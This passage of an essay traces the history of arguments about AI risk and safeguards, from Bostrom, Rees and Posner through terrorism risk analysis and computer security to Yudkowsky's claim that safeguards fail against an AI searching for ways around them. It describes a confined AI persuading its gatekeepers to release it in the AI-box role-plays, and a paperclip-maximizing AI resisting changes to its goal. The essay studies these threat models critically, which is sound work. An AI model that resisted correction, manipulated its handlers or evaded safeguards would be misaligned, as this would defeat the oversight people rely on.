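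His entry on pathogens contains a case that looks closer to AI. Australian researchers trying to make a contraceptive virus for mice, for pest control, accidentally produced a mousepox virus that killed every unvaccinated mouse and half of the vaccinated ones. So a well-meaning laboratory can create something lethal by mistake, and it can defeat a safeguard. But the virus's resistance to the vaccine involved no planning, and researchers who developed a better vaccine would have had to contend only with random mutation.

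Bostrom did recognize that accidents and deliberate acts can overlap. He meant cases where people knowingly risk an accident, as nuclear powers do when they keep missiles on hair-trigger alert. A state may even make its weapons less safe on purpose, because an enemy has more to fear from a threat that nobody fully controls. In these cases a deliberate choice makes an accident more likely, whereas in the AI case the accident comes first and produces something that makes its own choices.

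### What the 2002 paper leaves out

*Existential Risks* contains little about an AI that works around safeguards. A bad outcome depends on whether the machine has mistaken goals, whether those goals conflict with the safeguards, and whether the machine has the power to act on them. Bostrom supposed that the goals are mistaken, and he took the power for granted with the phrase "assuming its enormous intellectual advantage gives it the power to do so". He didn't consider whether the goals conflict with safeguards, because his scenario contains no off-switch, supervisor or isolated computer.

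The rest of the paper adds little. In one of the shrieks, a badly programmed superintelligence "takes over", but Bostrom did not describe how, or who tries to prevent it. The paper comes closest to describing a scheming opponent with the "upload", a human mind transferred from a brain to a computer, which improves itself until it is far ahead of everyone else and may then stop other people from following. Bostrom called this upload egoistical, and its motives were inherited from a person.

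Bostrom also distrusted stories about fighting machines. He suggested that people judge the future partly by films and novels, and so overestimate the likelihood of whatever makes a good story, which he called "good-story bias". Films show human heroes driving off an invasion of robot warriors, but hardly ever show humanity going extinct without warning, because few people would enjoy watching that. In a footnote, he called the chance that robots of roughly human ability would exterminate us in a conventional war "extremely small".

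Any argument that treats AI as an opponent is open to the suspicion that people find it plausible because a battle of wits with a machine makes a very good story. Bostrom advised giving more credence to dull possibilities and less to exciting ones, which would favor scenarios in which a superintelligence wins before anybody notices a battle. But dullness alone does not make a scenario likely, so the advice is sound only as far as fiction has distorted our estimates, and nobody knows how far that is. Bostrom called the psychology of risk perception "messy" and urged care in applying it to existential risks.

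### Rees on terror and error

In *Our Final Century* (2003), Rees, Britain's Astronomer Royal, put the odds that civilisation would survive to 2100 at no better than 50:50. Bostrom later reported these as odds on whether "we" would survive, which sounds like extinction. But Rees said in an interview, Vision's *Our Fragile Future*, that he meant a setback as bad as a catastrophic nuclear war, and that he thought it unlikely that everyone would die.

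Rees's *Our final hour* (2003, American edition) covers the new dangers of the century in a chapter called "Post-2000 threats: terror and error". Other chapters cover asteroids and other natural hazards, human damage to the Earth, and extreme risks, but AI does not appear in any chapter title.

Rees worried most about how much harm one person would soon be able to do. In *A planet on the brink of oblivion*, a newspaper article about his book, Rees (2003) imagined millions of independent fingers on the button of a doomsday machine, so that a single irrational act or error could kill everybody. Disaster could be likely even if nearly everyone were sane and careful. Suppose a million people each have such a button and a one-in-a-million chance of pressing it in a given year. The chance that nobody presses it is 0.999999 multiplied by itself a million times, or about 37%, which leaves a 63% chance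 of disaster within the year.

This calculation is the same whether people press the button out of malice or clumsiness. According to Turney (2003), in *Our Final Century by Martin Rees*, Rees bet $1,000 that an accidental or deliberate release of engineered pathogens would kill a million people by 2020, and hoped to lose. Accidents and attacks can be counted together because both risks depend on a large population, in which a few people will be careless and a few murderous, and the estimate doesn't require knowing how clever any one of them is. With a single superintelligence, there is no population to average over, and the difficulty lies entirely in how clever it is.

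Rees included AI among his dangers. Turney lists super-intelligent robots beside genetically modified organisms and nanotechnology, and Park names superintelligent computers among the new century's hazards. But Turney reports that "bio-error or bio-terror" alarmed Rees more, because engineered viruses were closer to reality. Campbell's review, *Our Final Century* (2003), repeats the book's dubious reassurance that if the nearer dangers strike, technology will never get far enough for supercomputers to take over. In the interview with Vision, Rees called information technology "benign" because he thought it improved people's lives without using more raw materials.

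Rees seems to have regarded AI as a real but distant danger, and he said little about how it would do its damage. By 2015, when he wrote *Organic Intelligence Has No Long-Term Future*, he thought that concern about advanced AI was rightly growing and that people disagreed mainly about how soon it would arrive.

### Posner puts AI among the laboratory accidents

Posner's *Catastrophe: Risk and Response* (2004) used a more elaborate classification. According to Parson's review, *The Big One* (2007), Posner divided catastrophes into natural ones, scientific accidents, unintended results of productive activity, and intentional ones. He examined one of each in detail: asteroid impacts, a particle-accelerator disaster, global warming and bioterrorism.

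Posner grouped AI with the scientific accidents, alongside accelerators and nanotechnology. But the passages quoted in *Richard Posner on AI Dangers*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI, formerly the Singularity Institute), do not read much like descriptions of an accident. Posner thought that humans might become "the twenty-first century's chimpanzees", with robots caring as little for us as we do for other primates. He also wrote that unless programmers were careful, robots might "prove indiscriminately destructive and turn on their creators". The words "indiscriminately destructive" could also describe an explosion, but "turn on their creators" implies an agent.

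Like Bostrom and Yudkowsky, Posner saw that a robot need not be conscious or have emotions to be dangerous. Yet he also worried, as MIRI points out, that robots would become aware of themselves, reconsider their goals and refuse to take orders from "a dumber species", a rebellion that Yudkowsky had called absurd. A review from the Mises Institute, a libertarian think tank, quotes Posner's fear that superintelligent robots might kill us, put us in zoos, or enslave us by mind control as in the film *The Matrix*. This fear is a clear example of what Bostrom called good-story bias.

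Posner's book gave AI little space. Parson writes that Posner quickly set superintelligent machines aside because they would need decades of scientific progress to become a real threat. The blogger Peter (2005), in *Catastrophe*, admired the book but was disappointed that it didn't say more about AI. So Posner never applied to AI the cost-benefit analysis he recommended for catastrophes in general.

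The method multiplies the probability of a disaster by the loss it would cause, and compares the result with the cost of prevention. *Efficient Responses to Catastrophic Risk* (Posner, 2006) uses tsunamis to explain that annual costs must be compared with annual expected losses, not the total damage of one wave. If a tsunami kills 200,000 people on some coast once a century, the expected loss is 2,000 lives a year. Sirens that would save half of those people would have a benefit of 1,000 lives a year, to be weighed against their annual cost.

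The accelerator disaster shows how the method works when the probability is almost unknown. Some physicists had raised the possibility that colliding nuclei might create a "strangelet", a hypothetical particle that would convert the matter around it until it consumed the Earth. Most experts thought this extremely unlikely. Two teams estimated an upper limit on the probability from the Moon's survival through billions of years of cosmic ray strikes. Parson reports that the team at the European laboratory CERN put the limit at 1 in 500 million per year, and the team at the American laboratory Brookhaven put it at 1 in 500,000. With six billion people at risk, those limits correspond to 12 and 12,000 expected deaths a year.

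A thousandfold range is uncomfortably wide, but it at least gives people a limit to argue about. Cosmic rays striking the Moon had already produced collisions similar to the experiment's, and strangelets cannot change their behaviour to mislead physicists. There was no comparable evidence for superintelligence. The other half of the calculation, how much loss a safeguard would prevent, would have been no easier to estimate. Tsunami sirens save a predictable share of lives because the wave does not change course in response to them. If a machine can respond to a safeguard, nobody can estimate how much loss the safeguard prevents without first predicting the machine's response.

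Posner's remedy followed from how he classified the risks. He reasoned that technology causes scientific accidents, so slowing it down may be the right response. In *How to reduce the catastrophic risks*, a chapter of the book, he took modest comfort in thinking that the truly terrifying dangers were some decades away, which left time to prepare. Bostrom came to nearly the opposite conclusion about AI.

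### The confined superintelligence

In *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2003), Bostrom described superintelligence in much more detail. He wrote that it could take the initiative and make its own plans, so it might be better to think of it as an autonomous agent than as a tool. Humans are rarely willing slaves, he wrote, but a superintelligence could have serving humanity as its top goal, with no wish to free itself. It could equally well have an arbitrary goal, such as making as many paperclips as possible, and "resist with all its might any attempt to alter this goal".

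With that phrase, Bostrom introduced the conflict missing in 2002. The machine resists because changing its goal would mean fewer paperclips. He added that it might well be able to "thwart any attempt" to stop it, whether by killing other agents, changing their minds or blocking their interference.

He then considered a safeguard in which a "fettered superintelligence" runs on an isolated computer and can communicate only through text. Bostrom thought it might still escape by persuading its handlers to release it. Vinge's prisoner had relied instead on a million-to-one advantage in speed. Bostrom's definition of superintelligence already covered persuasion, because it included far outperforming people in social skills.

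He wrote that there was even "some preliminary experimental evidence that this would be the case", citing only a web page by Yudkowsky. He had just said that the machine *might* be able to get out, so the evidence appears to support a stronger claim than his own.

### What the role-plays can show

In 2002, Yudkowsky played a confined AI in text role-plays with two volunteer gatekeepers, and both agreed to release him. Neither volunteer had much at stake, and Yudkowsky did not publish the transcripts.

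In *Re: AI-Box Experiments*, a mailing list post, Yudkowsky (2002) explained that people kept telling him they would build an AI and keep it confined until it convinced them that it was Friendly. When he objected that it could manipulate them, they replied that they could not imagine anything it could say that would persuade them against their will. He wanted to prove them wrong. Even without an experiment, their plan has a weakness, because a sufficiently persuasive AI would convince them to release it whether or not it was Friendly.

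Two cases are enough to refute the claim that no determined person could be persuaded, since a single genuine counterexample would do so. They are too few to show how often gatekeepers give in. Even if the true rate were only 22%, two volunteers would both give in about one time in 20, so by the usual 95% standard the result is compatible with gatekeepers holding firm more than three-quarters of the time. People who volunteer for such a game may also not be typical.

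In *Re: AI-Box Experiments*, Hal Finney (2002) called the experiments fascinating but raised the question of whether the gatekeepers had been as committed as they said. He would never have believed that people who seemed firmly committed could change their minds in two hours of conversation, and he wondered what the gatekeepers had imagined would happen if they did. He proposed that outsiders question each gatekeeper in public beforehand and suggest reasons for keeping the AI in. A change of mind would be far more impressive if readers could see how convinced the person had been at the start.

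Finney's proposal was a good one, partly because it did not require Yudkowsky to reveal anything about the private conversation. But it would not have settled whether what persuaded the volunteers would also persuade a real guard. A volunteer who gives in loses a game, while a real guard might believe that giving in would kill everyone. Without transcripts, nobody else can tell whether the same approach would work on both.

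Some of the differences between the role-plays and a real confinement suggest that the role-plays understate the risk. Yudkowsky is human and had a couple of hours with each person. A real superintelligence would by definition be more persuasive, might have months and a staff of handlers to choose from, and could offer help worth having. So a failure by Yudkowsky would not have been very reassuring. The role-plays also don't show whether a confined AI would try to get out, because Yudkowsky played one that did. They give some reason to doubt a safeguard that consists of one person's resolve, but outsiders could not examine the evidence, so even calling it "preliminary" is generous.

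### Friendly, and soon

Like Yudkowsky, Bostrom wanted a superintelligence whose top goal was friendliness, and he proposed this instead of a stronger box. He argued that such a goal would last. An agent whose top goal is X would use that goal to judge whether to change itself into one that wants Y. Since the changed agent would probably do less for X, it would reject the change. Bostrom compared it to a true friend, who would not choose to become somebody who wished you harm.

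He noted that people may not work like this, because they have competing desires and often no clear top goal, and he thought this was a good reason to build a superintelligence that had one. But the argument applies to any top goal, including making paperclips, so it has the same drawback as Yudkowsky's nightly check, which is that a mistaken goal would last just as well as a good one.

Even so, Bostrom wanted superintelligence developed "with great care, as soon as possible", because if it arrived before nanotechnology it could help protect people from nanotechnology's dangers. If nanotechnology came first, people would have to survive those dangers and then the dangers of superintelligence. Suppose that each technology brings a 10% chance of extinction. The chance of surviving both is 81% (0.9 × 0.9) if nanotechnology comes first, and 90% if superintelligence comes first and then completely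 removes the danger from nanotechnology.

The calculation assumes that superintelligence is equally risky whenever it arrives. If hurrying leaves less time to get the top goal right, and so raises the risk from 10% to 19%, the advantage of going first disappears. Bostrom did not estimate how much hurrying would raise the risk.

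## 2001 to 2008: how analysts of terrorism and computer security treated an intelligent attacker

By the time Posner's book appeared in 2004, the US government was trying to quantify the risk of terrorism. It therefore had to estimate the risk from people who are trying to cause a disaster, a problem that Rasmussen's reactor team had set aside in 1975.

Analysts of terrorism and computer security dealt with human opponents, and their work is better described as a parallel to the AI argument than as an influence on it, although Yudkowsky did adopt the term "security mindset" from computer security in 2017. The parallel is useful because these analysts quantified what changes when a hazard can choose its actions.

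### Threat times vulnerability times consequence

After the attacks of September 2001, the federal government gave states money to prepare for terrorism and had to decide how to share it out. In fiscal 2004 the main grant programme gave Wyoming $28.34 for each resident and New York $4.10, although terrorists had attacked New York twice in eleven years. The Congressional Research Service (2007), in *The Department of Homeland Security's Risk Assessment Methodology*, divided the official attempts to measure risk into three stages. Until 2003 officials more or less equated a place's risk with its population. In 2004 and 2005 they added together scores for threat, critical infrastructure and population density. From fiscal 2006 the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) used a product:

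risk = threat × vulnerability × consequence

Threat is the chance that somebody attacks, vulnerability is the chance that the attack succeeds, and consequence is the loss if it does. Suppose a port has a one-in-50 chance of an attack each year, half of all attacks would succeed, and a success would cost $1 billion. Multiplying the three gives a risk of 1/50 × 1/2 × $1 billion, or $10 million a year. A product makes more sense than a sum because a target that nobody would attack has no risk, however many people live there. Rasmussen's team made the same calculation for a broken pipe, with the break in place of the attack.

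In practice, DHS found it so hard to distinguish the vulnerability of different areas that by fiscal 2007 it in effect gave them all a value of one. That amounts to assuming that every attack succeeds, so a city that improved its defences would not have lowered its vulnerability score. The National Research Council's *Review of the Department of Homeland Security's Approach to Risk Analysis* (2010) later found numerous shortcomings in how the department applied the formula.

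In *Some Limitations of "Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence"* (2008), the risk analyst Louis Anthony Cox objected that the formula makes no adjustment for correlations among its three terms, a problem that better numbers would not have removed. Attackers choose their targets partly by how easy they are to hit, so threat depends on vulnerability.

A depot might have good guards on half the days of the year, when an attack would succeed one time in ten, and bad guards on the other half, when it would succeed nine times in ten. Its average vulnerability is 50%. If lightning could start a fire only when the guards lapsed, about half of strikes would do so. But an attacker who watches the gate for a week will choose a bad day and succeed nine times in ten, so the average understates the attacker's chance of success by almost half.

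An analyst who knew about the guards could correct that estimate. Correcting it is harder after the defender spends money to make a target safer, because the attackers may then go somewhere else.

### Two sites, a storm and an attacker

Suppose a defender has two sites, A and B, and each would lose 100 units if struck. The defender can remove 90 units of loss, all at one site or split between them. If the one coming strike is a storm, it has a 90% chance of hitting A and a 10% chance of hitting B.

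Protecting only A cuts the loss there to 10 and leaves the loss at B at 100. The expected loss from the storm is then 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 100 = 19. Moving any protection to B raises it, since each unit moved adds 0.9 at A and removes only 0.1 at B.

An attacker who sees that only A has protection will strike B, and the loss will be 100. The defender does better to split the protection equally, because the loss is then 55 whichever site the attacker strikes.

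| Where the 90 units go | Expected loss from the storm | Loss from an attacker who sees the defence |
|---|---|---|
| All to A | 19 | 100 |
| Half to each | 55 | 55 |
| All to B | 91 | 100 |

The best plan against the storm is therefore one of the two worst against the attacker. More weather records would not help, because the nine-in-ten figure is correct but has no bearing on where the attacker goes.

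As a general rule, a defender facing a passive hazard such as a storm works out the average loss under each possible defence and picks the defence with the lowest. The probabilities used in the average are the same for every defence. Against an attacker, the defender instead works out the attacker's best response after seeing each defence, then picks the defence for which that response does the least harm.

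In *Nature plays with dice*, Golany, Kaplan and colleagues (2009) worked out how best to divide a protection budget among many sites, assuming that each unit of protection at a given site reduces the loss there by the same amount. The best policy against chance is to concentrate protection on the sites where it has the most effect, while the best policy against an adversary is to spread it to reduce the worst loss. Neither policy matches the common practice of dividing a budget in proportion to risk.

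The attacker in the example wants to do as much damage as possible, so its best reply is easy to find. The rule also applies to opponents without malice. The best reply of Bostrom's paperclip machine to any safeguard would be whatever led to the most paperclips. Planning for the most harmful reply is cautious in such a case, because an opponent with some other aim can do no more harm than that and will often do less.

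### When the estimate changes the attack

Brown and Cox (2011), in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts*, later gave examples in which the analysis itself affects the danger. Suppose experts rank five possible attacks from most to least likely. An attacker who sees the ranking avoids the top two, because the defender has probably prepared for them, and the bottom two, because they probably would not work, so he chooses the third. However carefully the experts reasoned, the attacks they thought most likely then have no chance of happening, whereas publishing an earthquake forecast does not change the chance of an earthquake.

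Keeping the analysis secret only partly helps, because the attacker may also learn things that the defender does not know. In another of Brown and Cox's examples, attack A has a 30% chance of succeeding and attack B a 60% chance, and either would kill a million people. Defending heavily against one attack would cut its toll to 100,000, and defending lightly against both would cut each attack's toll to 200,000. A conventional analyst would predict that the attacker will choose B and recommend defending against it.

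But suppose the attacker can find out beforehand whether B will work. Six times in ten he learns that it will, and uses it. Otherwise he uses A, which works 30% of the time. Defending only against B saves an average of 0.6 × 900,000 lives, or 540,000. Defending lightly against both saves an average of 0.6 × 800,000 plus 0.4 × 0.3 × 800,000, or 576,000. The defender's estimates of 30% and 60% were accurate, but the defender wrongly assumed that the attacker would act on the same information.

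Records of past attacks can mislead for a similar reason. Brown and Cox imagined a defender who knows from such records that attacks of type A succeed 46% of the time and attacks of type B only 11%, but not that well-trained attackers carried out most of the type A attacks and novices nearly all of the type B ones. The well-trained attackers succeeded 50% of the time with A and 91% with B, and the novices 5% with A and 10% with B. If the defender strengthens A because of its higher overall success rate and the attackers switch to B, each group's success rate roughly doubles.

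This case is made up, and the defender could avoid the error by recording who carried out each attack. But it shows how a long and accurate record can lead to the wrong defence when, unlike a valve's record, it reflects attackers' past choices.

### A reactor method applied to bioterrorism

The largest dispute over how to treat an intelligent attacker concerned a bioterrorism assessment that the Department of Homeland Security completed in 2006. The assessment ranked 28 biological agents by risk, using an event tree that ran from a group's decision to attack, through its choice of agent and target, to the number of casualties. Experts supplied a probability for each branch, including those for the terrorists' decisions.

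In slides shown to reviewers in August 2006, a contractor cited Rasmussen's study as a source for the method and described the translation from reactor accidents to bioterrorism as "in general straightforward", although the study had left out sabotage. DHS (2008) later attached the slides to a defence of the assessment.

The reviewers, a committee of the National Research Council, which advises the US government on science, disagreed with the contractor in their final report in 2008. They objected to treating a terrorist's decisions purely as random events, an approach they thought suitable for natural disasters. The probability that an adversary will choose a course of action, they wrote, "should be an output of analysis, not an input". They also reported mathematical mistakes and needless complexity, and recommended that nobody base decisions on the assessment until DHS had corrected it.

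In *Scientists Urge DHS to Improve Bioterrorism Risk Assessment* (2008), Parnell, Borio and colleagues, who had all served on the committee, used the attacks of September 2001 to illustrate the problem. Experts would have assigned a small probability to al-Qaeda choosing the World Trade Center and another to its using airliners as weapons. Multiplying these probabilities together and then by the number of deaths would have made the risk look insignificant, whereas the terrorists picked the plan that suited them best.

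This illustration is weaker than the committee's general criticism. Any particular plot is unlikely beforehand, but an event tree is supposed to add up all the plots, so the total probability can still be large. A more serious problem arises when officials change the defences without updating the probabilities.

*Improving the Department of Homeland Security's Biological Threat Risk Assessment*, a chapter of the National Research Council report, presented the committee's alternative, which included a model with three moves. The government first invests in defences, such as 100 million doses of one anthrax vaccine or another, on a scale too large to hide. The attacker sees these defences and chooses the attack that will do the most damage. The government then limits the damage with whatever it has already bought. Working backwards from the last move identifies the investments that minimise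 the damage from the attacker's best reply, as in the example of the two sites.

DHS (2008) replied that its experts had already allowed for the terrorists' intelligence when they gave their probabilities, and reported that one committee member had accepted that this was possible. It also commissioned a technical note from two risk analysts, Barry Ezell and Detlof von Winterfeldt, who argued that every probability is conditional on what people currently know, for terrorism as for machinery. They said analysts can start from the present defences and reassess the probabilities when the defences change. Of seven experts consulted, five broadly agreed, and the other two wanted other methods used alongside probabilities.

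Both sides accepted that attack probabilities shift when defences do, so they were closer than the tone of the exchange suggests. They disagreed about whether experts could supply the new probabilities. Experts can perhaps do this for one set of defences, but an agency deciding what to buy has to compare many. Ten possible purchases give 1,024 combinations, and the experts would have to imagine how terrorists would respond to each one. A model of the attacker's choice can produce all those responses from a single description of what the attacker wants and can do. The committee therefore had the better argument about where to spend money.

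On another point, DHS reasonably objected that the committee's models unrealistically assumed terrorists would know which choices do the most damage. It argued that even the government, with far better tools, could not always predict the effects of a biological attack. A realistic model would need to use the damage that attackers *expect* to cause, which is hard to find out.

The committee also recommended red teaming, in which people play the part of the terrorists and try to win. This is fairly cheap and can expose options that the defenders have overlooked. It depends on the players thinking of most of what the real attackers would, which seems a reasonable hope when both are human. People playing a superintelligence would be much less likely to manage this. Anyone trying to calculate its best reply would have the same problem, because the calculation can include only the moves that the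 analyst has thought of.

### Satan's computer

Computer security specialists had been dealing with the same difference for longer. In *Programming Satan's Computer* (1995), the Cambridge computer scientists Ross Anderson and Roger Needham discussed cryptographic protocols, the short exchanges of messages by which computers prove their identity to each other. Specialists kept finding mistakes in well-known protocols years after publication, even though a protocol may have only two to five messages.

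Anderson and Needham blamed the opponent, who can read, alter and redirect messages. Ordinary programmers, they wrote, contend with "Murphy's computer", on which whatever can go wrong eventually does. They compared a network under an enemy's control to a computer run by Satan, which gives subtly wrong answers at the worst possible moment. In *Foreword to Security Engineering by Ross Anderson* (2001), Bruce Schneier, a cryptographer and popular writer on security, also distinguished writing a program that survives random faults from writing one that survives an intelligent adversary.

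One of the mistakes was in a protocol that Needham had helped design in 1978. Alice wants to talk to Bob. She sends him a random number, encrypted so that only Bob can read it. Bob sends back her number with one of his own, encrypted so that only Alice can read them. She returns Bob's number to him. Since only Alice could have read it, Bob concludes that he is talking to her.

Now suppose Alice starts a conversation with Charlie, who is dishonest. Charlie decrypts her opening message, encrypts it again for Bob and sends it on as though Alice had written to Bob. Bob's reply is encrypted for Alice, so Charlie can't read it, but he doesn't need to. He passes it to Alice, who takes it for Charlie's own reply, decrypts it and sends him Bob's number. Charlie forwards the number to Bob, who now believes that Charlie is Alice. (Anderson and Needham compared this to playing postal chess against two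 grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves to the other.)

No one noticed the flaw for 17 years. A faulty network might lose, delay or garble messages for all that time without ever producing this sequence of messages, and honest users would have had no trouble. The repair was to put the parties' names in the messages, so that Alice would see Bob's name where she expected Charlie's.

That repair requires almost no sacrifice, whereas the defender of the two sites who guards against an attacker loses 55 instead of 19 to the average storm. Preparing for an adversary can require a large sacrifice when it moves protection away from the most likely accidents, and a small one when it closes a gap. Anderson and Needham even hoped that lessons from programming against an adversary ("Satan's computer") would help people program against accidental faults ("Murphy's").

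Computer security analysts did not expect to close every gap. Mathematical checks of protocols had found many flaws, and rules of thumb helped designers avoid the familiar ones, but now and then someone would come up with "a new and pernicious twist".

In March 2008 Schneier wrote in *The Security Mindset* that engineers concentrate on making things work, while security people think about how somebody could make them fail. He recalled opening an ant farm with a friend and finding a card to send off for the ants. The friend was surprised that a company would post ants, but Schneier was more interested that it would send them to any address he wrote on the card. One student on a University of Washington course had collected her car from a garage by giving only her surname, and wondered who else could have collected it.

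Several readers objected in the comments that good engineers think about failure all the time. Another reader, Pat Cahalan, replied that engineers mostly consider unintelligent failures, such as a flood under a building or lightning on a power line, while security people consider failures that somebody causes on purpose. He added that listening to the engineer is often wiser, because natural events can be far more likely than malicious ones.

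### What limits a human attacker

Cahalan's qualification matters because best-reply reasoning leaves out how often anyone attacks. Suppose a storm strikes the two sites every year and an attacker only once in 20 years. If A alone is protected, losses average 19 a year from storms and 5 from attacks (100 divided by 20), a total of 24. If the protection is split, they average 55 from storms and 2.75 from attacks, a total of nearly 58. Splitting is better only if there are more than four attacks for every five storms. An undefended site might attract more attacks, so their frequency may depend partly on the defence, but it would have to rise a great deal to change the answer.

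Terrorism killed few people in the United States and Canada. Schneier, in *Terrorist Attacks and Comparable Risks, Part 1*, cited a comparison in which deaths would have to increase 35-fold to reach one per 100,000 people a year, a level at which regulators begin to find a risk unacceptable. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, an American research organisation, criticised the bioterrorism assessment for concentrating on severe scenarios and paying little attention to what was known about terrorists' intentions and abilities. The National Research Council had criticised it from the opposite direction.

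Human attackers also have limited budgets. The National Research Council pointed out that terrorists cannot afford to develop an attack with every major pathogen, just as the government cannot afford every defence. A group may have no smallpox virus, or it may have some but fear that using it might start an epidemic among its own people. The committee's models include such limits as constraints on the attacker's choice, so the attacker picks the best reply those limits allow.

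Attackers also make mistakes. If the attacker in the two-site example wrongly believes that A is undefended and strikes it, the loss is only 10. Even successful attackers are often less ingenious than the word "adversary" suggests. Anderson and Needham cited surveys of banks and electricity meters in which most security failures came from people exploiting blunders. One large British bank had put each customer's encrypted PIN on the cash card without linking it to the account number, so a thief could write somebody else's account number on his own card and use his own PIN. Blunders like this also mean that an attacker may need very little ingenuity to succeed.

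Finally, attackers can be deterred. Brown and Cox observed that deterrence has no role in the analysis of safety systems but matters in security, because a defender may prevent an attack by showing that it will probably fail. Threats of retaliation are less dependable. Keohane and Zeckhauser argued in *Ecology of Terror Defense* that such threats, on which the Cold War powers had relied, could not be the main way of containing terrorists.

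These limits would apply only partly to an AI. Poor odds could deter a machine that weighs its chances, even if it felt no fear, and an early system might have few resources and make many mistakes. But its resources and skill could grow, and a threat of punishment would work only if the punishment interfered with its goal. Analysts of terrorism could check their assumptions against groups that had already attacked, but in 2008 nobody had a comparable record for advanced AI.

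## 2006 to 2008: Yudkowsky's argument that safeguards fail against an AI that searches for ways around them

Yudkowsky (2008) began from this missing record in *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk*. The chapter appeared in *Global Catastrophic Risks*, which Bostrom edited with the astronomer Milan Ćirković, but Yudkowsky had been circulating drafts since the summer of 2006. The chapter contains probably the shortest early statement of the case against relying on safeguards: "No system is secure that searches for ways to defeat its own security."

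The argument behind that sentence runs through a 38-page chapter that covers a good deal else, and Yudkowsky did not number its steps. In order, they go roughly like this:

1. Nobody has a record of AI catastrophes from which to work out a small annual probability, or a well-tested model that could rule one out.
2. A powerful AI is an *optimization process*, a system that reliably hits small targets in a large space of possibilities. An observer can sometimes predict where it will end up, but not the moves that will take it there.
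3. Programmers may give an AI the wrong target without noticing, because it behaves well for as long as they are testing it.
4. Once the AI is more intelligent than its programmers, it may resist their attempts to correct it, and it would probably win.
5. Nobody can therefore rely on a safeguard that works by overpowering or outwitting the AI.
6. The one indispensable protection is an AI that does not want to do harm.

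### No record, and no upper limit

Astronomers can give asteroid strikes a small annual probability, and physicists used the Moon's survival to put a limit on the strangelet risk that Posner examined. In a 2006 draft, Yudkowsky points out that nobody could do either for AI, and concludes that this makes an AI catastrophe "more worrisome, not less".

That is a little too quick, because ignorance doesn't make anything likely. There is no data to change someone's estimate of the chance that an advanced AI kills everybody, whether they start at one in ten or one in a million. The missing record removes a source of reassurance, but how much to worry depends on the rest of the argument.

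New machines that cannot plan also lack a record, but engineers can use Rasmussen's method and work from the failure rates of their parts. That method is little help with an AI, because the failure rates of its chips are almost useless for predicting which actions the program will choose. And if Yudkowsky was right about the later steps, even a long record would be of limited use, because it would cover only the years when AI was weaker than its makers.

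### Predicting the destination but not the route

A working car is a small target in Yudkowsky's sense. Almost every way of arranging the atoms of a Toyota Corolla produces scrap, so a process that repeatedly makes Corollas cannot be doing it by luck. Human designers hit such targets by planning, but natural selection hits similar ones, such as a working wing, without it.

Yudkowsky's main illustration is a friend driving him to the airport through a city he doesn't know. He can't predict any of the turns, but he can predict that they will arrive. He would predict the same if the friend lived on the other side of town and took different roads. In a reactor accident, by contrast, engineers can follow molten fuel through a floor step by step, but the fuel has no goal.

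Closing one road would fail as a safeguard, because the friend would take another and the passenger would still expect to catch his flight. To keep the car away from the airport, somebody would have to close every route, including the ones that only a local driver knows. Yudkowsky makes this point directly later in the chapter, when he imagines how a very fast but isolated AI might get better tools. If something blocks one path, the AI picks another, and it combines small advantages much as an intruder combines minor weaknesses to take full control of a computer.

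He also used chess as an example. He can't predict exactly where a stronger player will move, since if he could, he would be at least as strong himself, but he can confidently predict that he will lose. He was explaining why programmers have a chess program search for winning moves instead of giving it a list of moves, which would make it no better than whoever wrote the list. Programmers who use a search can't know in advance what it will find. A safeguard that relies on a list of forbidden moves therefore has the same limits as the person who wrote the list.

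Yudkowsky noted in passing that predicting the outcome an AI will reach requires knowing its target. Chess players know each other's target because the rules define it. But if an AI has a mistaken target, its builders presumably don't know what that target is, or they would have corrected it, so they can't predict its moves or the result. At most, they might predict steps that help with almost any target, which were the subject of Omohundro's argument.

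Natural selection is an awkward example for the argument because it is an optimization process without foresight. An AI could likewise be a powerful optimization process and still fail to anticipate a safeguard. The argument therefore also depends on the AI having foresight, which Yudkowsky assumed a superhuman AI would have.

### From capability to motive

Yudkowsky argued that people often assume an AI will do something because it could, a mistake he called the Giant Cheesecake Fallacy. In his example, someone reasons that a superintelligence could bake cheesecakes the size of cities and concludes that the future will be full of enormous cheesecakes, without asking whether the superintelligence would want to bake them. He saw the same mistake in the argument that people should not build a sufficiently powerful AI because it could overwhelm all human resistance, and in the promise that AI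 will save millions of lives because it could. He thought both arguments needed a reason to believe the AI would choose to act that way.

Yudkowsky called the division of a mind into "capability" and "motive" useful but anthropomorphic, which is partly why he preferred to talk about optimization processes and their targets.

The chapter opens with anthropomorphism, which Yudkowsky thought people commit without noticing. In an experiment published in 1996 by the psychologists Justin Barrett and Frank Keil, people who firmly believed that God could be in many places at once retold stories as though God were in one place, doing one thing at a time. Another group heard the same stories about a supercomputer called Uncomp, whose sensors covered every square centimetre of the Earth. This group made the same mistake, though less strongly. So someone can sincerely deny that an AI would be like a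 person and still imagine a confined AI behaving like a human prisoner.

People may keep assuming that a nonhuman mind has human desires even after someone points out the mistake. Yudkowsky gives the example of a pulp-magazine artist who draws a giant insect carrying off a woman in a torn dress. When someone objects that an insect would prefer other insects, the artist answers that an advanced insect would re-engineer itself to like soft skin. But an insect that likes hard shells has no reason to make that change. An argument that every intelligent machine would eventually want its freedom can go wrong in the same way.

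Yudkowsky's sentence about security isn't quite true of every search for weaknesses. Banks pay people to look for ways into their computers, and this makes the banks safer because the testers report what they find. Such a search is dangerous when the searcher means to exploit the weaknesses. For an AI, that means it already has a goal that the safeguard obstructs. If an AI has such a goal and enough ability, the insecurity follows almost immediately, but Yudkowsky gives no reason in that sentence to expect the goal.

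Yudkowsky seems to have meant the argument mainly as a rule for designers. He compared building an AI that searches for ways around its safeguards to pointing a shotgun at one's own foot, and advised the programmer to "write code that does something else instead". On this reading, such an AI has already gone wrong, and the designer needs to fix whatever made it start searching.

Ten years later, Yudkowsky set out the premises one by one in an exchange with the economist Bryan Caplan. The first was that intelligence can serve any goal, so AIs are not automatically nice. The second was that an AI need not hate people to hurt them, because they are made of atoms it could use for something else. Caplan (2016) agreed that AIs are not "automatically nice". This concedes little, since engineers usually succeed in building bridges that stay up, even though that isn't automatic either. The argument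 also needs a reason to think that builders trying to make an AI nice would fail.

### The smiling machine

The chapter's main example of such a failure comes from a 2001 proposal by the computer scientist Bill Hibbard to give intelligent machines an innate love of humans. Simple machines would first learn to recognise happiness in faces, voices and body language. Designers would then build the result into more intelligent machines, which would find human happiness rewarding and unhappiness unpleasant.

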